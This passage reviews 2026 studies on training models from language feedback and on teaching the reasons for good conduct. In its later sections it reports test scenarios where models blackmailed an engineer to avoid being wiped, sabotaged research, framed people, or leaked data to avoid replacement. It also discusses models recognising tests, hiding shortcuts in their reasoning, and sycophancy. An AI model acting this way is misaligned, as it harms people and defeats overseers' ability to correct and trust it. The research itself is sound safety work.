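Song and colleagues combine feedback with rewards. Their work on predicting critiques also includes a form of self-distillation in which the model writes a second answer after reading a critique. The researchers then train the model to give that second answer to the original question, without the critique. Each second answer gets the weight

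A = R(second answer) − average R(first answers),

where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a quarter of the first answers were correct, a correct second answer has a weight of 0.75 and a wrong one has a weight of −0.25, so the model learns to avoid it. Bad advice that leads to a wrong answer therefore counts against that answer, whereas SDPO would train the model to follow the advice. The disadvantage is that someone needs a way to check answers.

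If training compared second answers with each other, as GRPO would, the model would often learn nothing from the most helpful critiques. When critiques make second answers correct 95% of the time, for example, all eight answers in a group will be correct about two-thirds of the time (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66), and every weight in such a group would be zero.

The much larger Qwen3-235B again wrote the critiques, and the scores are again for first answers. A language model scored the creative writing on a scale of 1 to 10.

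| Task | Before training | Rewards only | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (%) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 80.2 |
| Shortest Path (%) | 3.4 | 38.5 | 83.0 |
| Binary Matrix (%) | 0.1 | 12.5 | 97.6 |
| MATH500 (%) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 54.8 |
| LitBench, creative writing | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 |

The gains were very large on the puzzles and small on maths. Predicting critiques did slightly better than self-distillation on all four reasoning tasks in the table and slightly worse on creative writing.

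To test whether the critiques' content mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence giving only whether the answer was correct. Self-distillation then worked less well on both maths and Knights and Knaves problems. The critiques must therefore have contributed more than a verdict, though some of this may have been the larger model's knowledge of how to solve the problems.

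Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, compared several kinds of feedback on a model's failed answers. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model still failed all four attempts at 29% of its training questions. They gave it each kind of feedback on those failures and asked it to try again.

| Feedback | Failed questions it then solved (%) |
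|---|---|
| "The generated solution is incorrect" | 7.1 |
| The same, plus the correct answer | 6.9 |
| A model's step-by-step critique | 55.4 |

Giving the model the correct answer was no more useful than telling it that its answer was wrong, so the critiques can't have worked just by leaking the final answer. A step-by-step critique may still contain much of the solution, which would help the model even if the explanation of the error had no effect. When Zhang and colleagues added revised answers to the training of Qwen3-8B, its average score on eight benchmarks was about 4.5% higher than with GRPO.

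### When a better teacher makes the model worse

Self-distillation trains a model without feedback (the student) to imitate the same model with feedback (the teacher). This should improve the student, on the assumption that the teacher gives better answers. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad proved in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (June 2026) that imitating the teacher doesn't always improve the student.

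Their first result concerns a single training step. Suppose a question has three possible answers, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The table below uses invented probabilities, and its last two columns show the student's probabilities after one small step with each method.

| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | After a step with SDPO's loss | After a step with the proposed repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
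| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.083 | 0.119 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.543 | 0.586 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.374 | 0.295 |
| Average reward | | 0.375 | 0.745 | 0.355 | 0.412 |

The teacher is twice as good as the student, yet a step towards it with SDPO's loss lowers the student's average reward. This happens because the step multiplies each answer's probability by (teacher/student)^0.1 and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The mediocre answer has by far the lowest ratio of teacher to student probability and loses about a third of its probability before rescaling, while the bad answer loses only 2%. Rescaling then makes the bad answer more likely than before, even though the teacher gives it a lower probability than the student did.

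The harm in this example is temporary, because repeated steps would eventually make the student match the teacher if the teacher stayed the same. A second result shows that self-distillation can also settle permanently on a worse policy. SDPO compares student and teacher one token at a time, taking the student's earlier tokens as given. If an early choice causes problems later, SDPO corrects the later tokens but doesn't attribute the problems to that choice.

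Agrawal and colleagues construct a problem with two decisions, in which the student and teacher differ only after one of the possible first choices. SDPO's updates leave the first decision unchanged and settle on an average reward of 1/3. Updates that take later disagreements into account change the first decision and reach 2/5. The problem is somewhat artificial, because in ordinary use the teacher receives the feedback before it evaluates the first token and may already give a bad opening a low probability.

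The proposed repair, DistIL, makes two changes. It replaces SDPO's loss at each position with

−Σ π_teacher(a) log π_student(a),

where the sum covers every possible next token a. A small step then moves each of the student's probabilities by the same fraction of its distance from the teacher's, 10% in the example. If the teacher is better on average, so is the updated student, at least for small steps and if the situations the student encounters stay the same. The second change is a term that makes an early token less likely when it leads to large disagreements later.

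With Qwen3-8B, DistIL averaged 76.1% on science questions, compared with 73.0% for SDPO and 71.1% for GRPO. On LiveCodeBench's programming problems, the scores were 48.2%, 46.7% and 40.5%. SDPO's lead over GRPO there was about four times DistIL's lead over SDPO, so the failures in the proofs seem to have only a limited effect on performance in practice.

A more important limitation for human feedback is that DistIL guarantees improvement only when the feedback makes the teacher better than the student. Error messages from programs and verified solutions usually meet this condition, but a person's comment may not if it is mistaken or the model misunderstands it.

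### Could people write the feedback?

Of the methods described so far, only the one from Scheurer and colleagues used comments written by people. Their 2023 study cost $40,000, which also covered comparisons, summaries and evaluations, so each comment cost at most $8. Annotators commented on outputs from a fixed model, so they could write all the comments in advance.

SDPO, DistIL and Song and colleagues' method need feedback on the model's latest attempts, which change as it learns. For example, 80 training steps with 32 questions each and eight attempts per question would produce 20,480 attempts. A large company could afford that many comments at $8 each, but training would have to stop after every step while people wrote them. People might instead comment on a small share of the attempts, or another model might be trained to imitate their comments. With the second option, it would again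 be unclear whose reasons the trained model is learning.

DistIL could in principle learn from human experts directly, since it needs only samples of what a teacher would write next. But an expert would have to continue the student's half-finished answers, including ones that had already gone wrong, which is much more tedious than writing a comment. None of these studies shows that the gains from error messages or a larger model's critiques would carry over to comments from ordinary users, which are often shorter and less precise.

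### Testing what a comment seems to mean

A user who rejects a recommended film with "I wanted something from the 90s" has stated a requirement that applies to every later suggestion. If the system misreads the comment as a request for a film about the 90s, it may rule out everything the user would like. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) describes TRACE, a system that treats its reading of each comment as a guess and tests it before relying on it. TRACE doesn't change a model's parameters, so what it learns applies only to the current user and task.

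TRACE keeps a list of requirements it has accepted. When a comment suggests a new one, such as "from the 1990s", TRACE makes several recommendations that satisfy the accepted requirements and the new one. If a reply contradicts any of these requirements, TRACE rejects the new one. If no reply does, TRACE accepts it and moves on to the next. A reply such as "I wanted a comedy" doesn't contradict the requirement about the decade, but it gives TRACE another requirement to test.

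More tests make a misreading less likely to go undetected. If each test contradicts a wrong requirement with probability q, the requirement passes m tests with probability (1 − q)^m. With q = 0.4, it passes one test 60% of the time and all of five tests 8% of the time.

Li and colleagues tested TRACE on a film recommendation task with simulated users. Each system could show the user up to 20 or 60 lists of recommendations. TRACE succeeded 73% of the time with 20 lists and 86% with 60. The best results for systems that simply gave the feedback to a language model were 42% and 48%. Those systems used Qwen3-4B, a small model, and a current one might do considerably better.

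The researchers also measured how much it helped to know the reason for a rejection. At its usual settings, TRACE succeeded 90% of the time when the feedback could name a requirement that the films had violated, but only 51% of the time when the feedback could only contradict the requirement under test. Without a named requirement, TRACE has to guess which one to test next. In a code-breaking game with 60 possible requirements, three of them true, it tested an average of 51 guesses without named requirements and 18 with them.

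Testing also made the system more robust to errors. When Li and colleagues replaced half of the requirements extracted from the feedback with false ones, TRACE succeeded 60% of the time, while a system that immediately accepted every requirement succeeded 8% of the time. But TRACE relies on recognising contradictions correctly. When a language model replaced the hand-written rules for detecting contradictions, the success rate of a simpler version of TRACE fell from 57% to 21%.

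Like Colas and colleagues' agent, TRACE always has the true requirements among the possibilities it considers. People's wishes are often harder to list and can change during a conversation. Real users may also lose patience with several rounds of test recommendations. With a single test per requirement, TRACE needed only 4.4 rounds of feedback on average and still succeeded 65% of the time, which may be a better compromise.

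### Training models to use feedback in conversation

Developers can train the model itself to make better use of comments, instead of building a separate system to interpret them. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) turns maths problems into conversations between two models, a student and a teacher. The student tries to solve a problem. If its answer is wrong, the teacher, which can see the solution, gives a hint, and the student tries again. The student earns a reward of 1 if it finds the answer before the conversation reaches its maximum length, and 0 otherwise.

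The teacher's advantage comes from seeing the solution, so it doesn't have to be a better model than the student. It was told not to reveal the answer, and automated checks found that it revealed it in about 0.3% of cases. Hints can still give away a good deal without stating the answer. In one conversation about a differential equation, the teacher told the student which assumption was wrong and suggested a simpler equation to study. The student, Gemini 2.5 Flash without the new training, repeated its answer anyway.

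After training on maths alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash also made better use of hints in other subjects. The scores below count a problem as solved if the model found the answer at any point in the conversation.

| Task | Before training (%) | Ordinary reinforcement learning on maths (%) | Training on conversations about maths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI, abstract puzzles | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Codeforces, programming | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
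| Linguini, language puzzles | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

This transfer is useful because the model got better at learning from explanations in general, not just at the subject they covered. The evidence was more mixed on ten tasks without a teacher, such as Wordle and poker. The average rose by about five points, but three tasks accounted for most of the increase, and performance on a code-editing task got worse.

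Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, obtained similar results with a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B. Training on conversations about maths helped the model use feedback on programming, and the reverse was also true. The training also helped the model solve maths problems that a user revealed piece by piece, raising its accuracy from 62.7% to 69.9%. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 63.7%.

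Cook and colleagues also wanted the model to ask for information it lacked. They first trained it on conversations in which they had replaced some of its wrong answers with questions. The model wrote these questions with access to the solution, which was meant to make them useful. After reinforcement learning, the model was more than five times as likely to ask a clarifying question when a problem was incomplete, and it made far fewer premature guesses. Asking for missing information could be particularly valuable with human teachers, who often don't know what they have left out.

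Models wrote all the feedback in both studies. A stronger teacher gave more helpful hints at test time but made little difference in training, which suggests that a model can learn the skill from mediocre feedback. Neither study tested the trained models with human teachers.

### Following criticism that is wrong

Klissarov and colleagues ask whether this training could encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth, but they didn't test for it. The concern is reasonable because the teacher speaks only after a wrong answer, and a correct answer ends the conversation. The student therefore receives only deserved criticism and never has a reason to defend its answer.

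Users sometimes object to correct answers, and such objections matter more as models improve. Suppose a user objects to 90% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. About 69% of the objections are justified if the model is right 80% of the time, but only 32% are if it is right 95% of the time. In the latter case, a model that always gave in would spoil correct answers about twice as often as it fixed wrong ones. Developers could address this by including teachers who are sometimes mistaken during training and rewarding the model for keeping a correct answer.

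*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), points out that self-correction works poorly when the critic has the same blind spots as the model it is correcting. Even accurate feedback, such as a program's error message, can mislead a model that misidentifies the cause. Systems that save feedback for later use can also repeat a mistaken lesson indefinitely, just as a player falsely warned that something is dangerous may never test it.

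In programming and maths, a test or a known answer can show that feedback misled the model. Song and colleagues' method uses such checks to discourage wrong revisions. Summaries, recommendations and judgements about acceptable behaviour have no comparable test, and developers most need people's reasons in these cases.

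## Training on the reasons for good conduct

In 2026, several groups tested whether a language model behaves better in situations unlike its training if it also learns why an action is right.

The most prominent results come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) started from a fictional test in which earlier Claude models had sometimes resorted to blackmail. In the test, the model works as a company's email agent and has a goal such as serving American interests. The emails reveal that the company is about to wipe the model and that Kyle, who is in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle stopped the wipe. One reasoned that this "could be considered blackmail" but that its main goal came first.

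Two similar tests tempt the model to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Averaged across all three tests, Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action 22% of the time.

### Good responses with more and less deliberation

Kutasov and colleagues first had Claude write tens of thousands of situations much like the tests. They trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the model resisted the temptation. The rate of harmful actions fell only to 15%.

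They then generated new responses with an extra instruction in the prompt, and removed that instruction before training. The most effective instruction told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, and to object openly to unjust rules but leave the final decision to humans. The resulting responses discussed the ethics of the situation at greater length. In one, the model had a chance to alter performance data that made an unfair comparison. It wrote that changing the data would falsify records, and decided to make its case through proper channels.

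| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Approximate size (million tokens) | Harmful actions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22 |
| Good responses to test-like situations | 30 | 15 |
| The same, with more ethical deliberation | 29 | about 3 |
| A larger set with more ethical deliberation | 85 | about 1 |
| Advice to users about difficult decisions | 3 | about 1 |

The drop from 15% to 3% doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the plainer responses contained reasons too. In one, the model refused to sabotage a rival system because doing so "would compromise my integrity". The instruction may also have changed what the model did, for example by prompting it to raise the problem with people instead of just declining to cheat. Kutasov and colleagues got similar results after cutting each dataset to 8,000 examples, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference. But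 they didn't try control explanations, and some of the benefit may have come from longer or more careful responses, regardless of the reasons given.

### Advice about someone else's dilemma

The last row of the table is the most surprising. It comes from a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to raise the 10% limit on how much of the network automated defences can affect without human approval, because attackers are exploiting the delay while approval is pending. The limit was set after an automatic response cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to name a new figure, because it doesn't know the grid and the people responsible for it should decide. It suggests automating the defensive measures that are easiest to reverse, and asks whether the approval process itself could be faster.

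Nobody threatens to wipe the model in such conversations, and it has no emails to read or send. Even so, 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of situations that closely resembled the tests. (The post's introduction says that the advice reduced harmful actions to zero, but its later figures imply about 1%.)

Claude wrote the advice in several steps. In the last step, it revised each response using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this revision, harmful actions rose from about 1% to 19%. The unrevised responses covered the same dilemmas in the same format, so the increase is fairly good evidence that the content of the advice mattered. It doesn't show that the reasons were the important part, because the revision could also have changed what Claude recommended.

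Kutasov and colleagues also used an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misconduct than the three tests. The model trained on advice had the best overall score, ahead of the models trained on 30 and 85 million tokens of test-like situations. Anthropic's commercial models show a similar pattern. Sonnet 4.5 was trained on test-like situations, while Opus 4.5 was not. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

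### Principles first, then examples

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 turned to blackmail because its safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations. In situations its training didn't cover, they think, the model fell back on what it had learned from internet text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. As evidence, they found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They therefore trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. In one experiment, this reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

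Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, examined the order of training more closely. A model spec is a document that sets out how a model should behave, like Anthropic's constitution. Their method has three steps:

1. A model learns to predict ordinary text.
2. It trains on invented articles, reports and other documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.
3. It trains on conversations that show the intended behaviour.

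The second step is meant to influence what the model learns from the third. Li and colleagues illustrate this with conversations in which the assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie, which could be because it favors affordable things or because it favors American things. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that attributed the preference to affordability and another on documents that attributed it to support for America. They then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The first copy tended to prefer cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, and the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions.

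*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) gives a clearer example of the same effect. Two models assign trading voyages to crews. The first was trained on documents describing clerks who choose the most profitable crew, and the second on documents describing clerks who follow a charter. Under the charter, the voyage goes to the crew with the fewest voyages that year, among those that have enough skill and have not made three voyages that week. Both models then trained on the same 8,192 examples, in which the most profitable crew was always the one the charter required. When these were different crews, the first model chose the more profitable one 92% of the time, and the second followed the charter 90% of the time.

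Text determined which of several possible rules the model learned, as in the games where colour, shape and texture explained the rewards equally well. Here the model read the text before it saw any examples. However, these documents mostly described what clerks aim for, without giving reasons to think the aim is good.

### Rules with and without reasons

Li and colleagues compared models trained on three specs that contained the same five rules. One spec gave only the rules, another also explained the values behind them, and the third broke them into many detailed subrules. The second and third specs were equally long, and all three models trained on the same amount of text. Explanations and subrules both improved the models' conduct in new situations.

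Explanations had a clearer advantage in preventing models from reinterpreting their own safety rules to justify doing harm. With rules alone, Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases and Qwen3-32B in 6%. Subrules reduced these figures to 12% and 2%, and explanations to 2% and 0%. The subrules were as long as the explanations, so length can't account for the difference.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found little difference in a similar comparison. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, on three versions of five rules. One version gave no reasons, one attributed the rules to the model's constitution, and one justified four of the rules by the fifth, which was to support America. The three resulting models scored about the same on tests of misconduct and honesty. This evidence is limited because each version had only one training run. The reasons were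 also rather weak. For example, the model was supposed to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. By contrast, Li and colleagues' spec dealt directly with the temptations in their tests, and explained, for instance, how fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgement.

### Who wrote the reasons?

People chose the principles in these studies, and language models wrote nearly all of the training text. For the advice dataset, Claude picked the relevant principles from the constitution, invented the dilemmas, and wrote and revised the responses. BabbleLabble's annotators explained individual cases, whereas the people at Anthropic supplied a general document and Claude worked out what it implied for cases that no person had considered.

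The method is close to self-distillation, because Sonnet 4 wrote better advice when it could see the constitution, and training then taught it to respond that way without seeing it. This makes it practical to produce millions of tokens, but if Claude misunderstands a principle, the training will spread the misunderstanding. Google DeepMind had a similar problem when it tried to teach Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification of unclear requests. Each example was reasonable, but the model started asking for clarification even when asked "What is 1+1?"

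### What other groups found

Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its models behave well, and it designed many of the tests itself. Anthropic (2026) has since run simulations of agent misconduct on models from six developers, but these are its own simulations too.

Independent tests have confirmed the main result of *Model Spec Midtraining*. Li and colleagues tested their models as email agents that could leak data or endanger an employee to avoid being replaced. Baines and colleagues repeated these tests on the released models. The table shows how often each model took a harmful action.

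| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, original (%) | Qwen2.5-32B, repeated (%) | Qwen3-32B, original (%) | Qwen3-32B, repeated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 68 | 67 | 54 | 51 |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48 | 48 | 14 | 14 |
| Documents, then conversations with written reasoning | 5 | 3 | 7 | 11 |

The documents made a large difference to Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, the conversations alone produced most of the improvement, and the documents added only about three percentage points in the repeated test. Li and colleagues also found that Qwen3 came close to zero without the documents, given enough conversations to train on.

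The cheese result was less reliable. Documents that praise American things might make a model more pro-American whether or not it ever trains on cheese. To check this, Baines and colleagues calculated

T(both) − T(conversations only) − T(documents only) + T(neither),

where T is how strongly the model shows the value in question. Suppose the share of pro-American answers is 40% with neither kind of training, 45% with the conversations, 60% with the documents and 70% with both. The result is 70 − 45 − 60 + 40 = 5 points, so only five of the 30 points gained come from the documents changing what the model learns from the conversations. Across six models and two values, the result was clearly positive in six of 12 cases and marginally so in another. For Llama, the model that Li and colleagues had used, it was 16 points for America and slightly negative for affordability.

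A small amount of contrary data can also undo the effect. When Baines and colleagues changed 164 of the 8,192 crew assignments (2%) to favour profit over the charter, the charter model followed the charter 13% of the time, down from 90%. The same share of contrary examples raised Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% without the documents. The documents therefore gave some protection, but real training data could easily contain 2% bad examples.

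Rules that appeared only in the documents had a weak effect on the model's behavior. The crew assignments demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules. The model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the other two 53% of the time with the charter documents and 19% of the time without them. The improvement was smaller when the documents described these two rules without worked examples, so part of the gain may have come from the examples rather than the principles.

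OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports mostly negative results from an experiment with a model similar to o4-mini. One version trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action, including why they avoided the alternative, and another trained on documents about AIs that choose the wrong one. After training in reasoning, the two versions behaved about equally well in most conversations. Both did at least as well in conversations as a version trained without the documents, but neither did better as an agent. The similarity between the two versions suggests that the subject of the documents mattered more than the lesson. But the documents were stories about individual choices rather than explanations of a spec, and the model had no later training on good conduct. Li and colleagues got their best results by combining explanations of a spec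 with later training on good conduct.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports more positive results for Gemini 3 Flash. Training on conversations improved the model on all four safety tests, and training on documents improved it on most of them. In one test, the model acts as a therapist while another model plays a client who tries to get it to endorse a delusion.

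### Does the model know that it is in a test?

A model could score well by recognising tests and behaving well only in them. Suppose a model still does harm in 22% of the cases that it takes to be real, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fraction r of the tests, the measured rate is

0.22 × (1 − r).

With r = 0.86, this gives 3%, the same figure that Kutasov and colleagues got from responses with more deliberation. They didn't measure how often their models recognised a test before and after training, so we can't rule this out from the figures alone.

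Kutasov and colleagues point out that their models had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so it can't have been in their pretraining data. But a model can recognize that a story is staged without having seen it before, particularly after training on thousands of similar traps. This objection applies less to the advice dataset because it doesn't resemble the tests. Still, that dataset could teach a model to recognize ethical dilemmas, and a staged dilemma is probably easier to recognize than a real one.

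OpenAI raises the same concern about its own results. Both sets of stories substantially improved results on only two of its conversation tests, a set of invented dilemmas and a blackmail scenario. A test built from real ChatGPT conversations showed no such improvement. The stories may have made the model better at spotting tests, but the real conversations also had less in common with the stories, which could explain the difference.

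In a discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one reader raised a related worry that a model with a sense of its own identity might conclude that its developers want it to display certain traits, and play along for the time being. One of the researchers replied that a model normally trains on the documents before it has learned who it is. For the tests of agents' misconduct, however, the researchers had started with models already trained as assistants, so the most important results don't have this safeguard. The researcher also accepted that a capable model might later work out that the documents were artificial, and thought that more realistic and varied documents would help.

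### When the text changes and the conduct doesn't

Training can change what a model writes about its conduct without improving the conduct. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from Google's production models, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

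If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure on the reasoning probably made the model mention them less often.

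Anthropic's method instead trains on examples in which the reasons and the action agree, and it doesn't penalise bad thoughts. Its main results also count harmful actions, so a model that had only learned to write well about ethics would have failed the tests. But once a model has trained on admirable reasoning, writing such reasoning is weaker evidence of why it acts. Li and colleagues offer a partial solution. On both Qwen models, training on documents and then on conversations without written reasoning worked better than training only on conversations with it, so developers may not need to train on the reasoning they want to monitor.

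A model's statements can differ greatly from its conduct. One of Baines and colleagues' charter models followed the charter 90% of the time and another 13%, yet they were about equally accurate about its rules and about equally likely to state a preference for rules over profit. Khursheed and colleagues' models could also give the reasons they had learned, but those reasons had little effect on their behavior. Google DeepMind's early models could list the intended traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

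Kutasov and colleagues found a closer connection between knowledge and conduct. Their experimental models that knew the constitution better also blackmailed less. However, these models had trained on different amounts and mixtures of text, and training on more documents could improve both without one causing the other.
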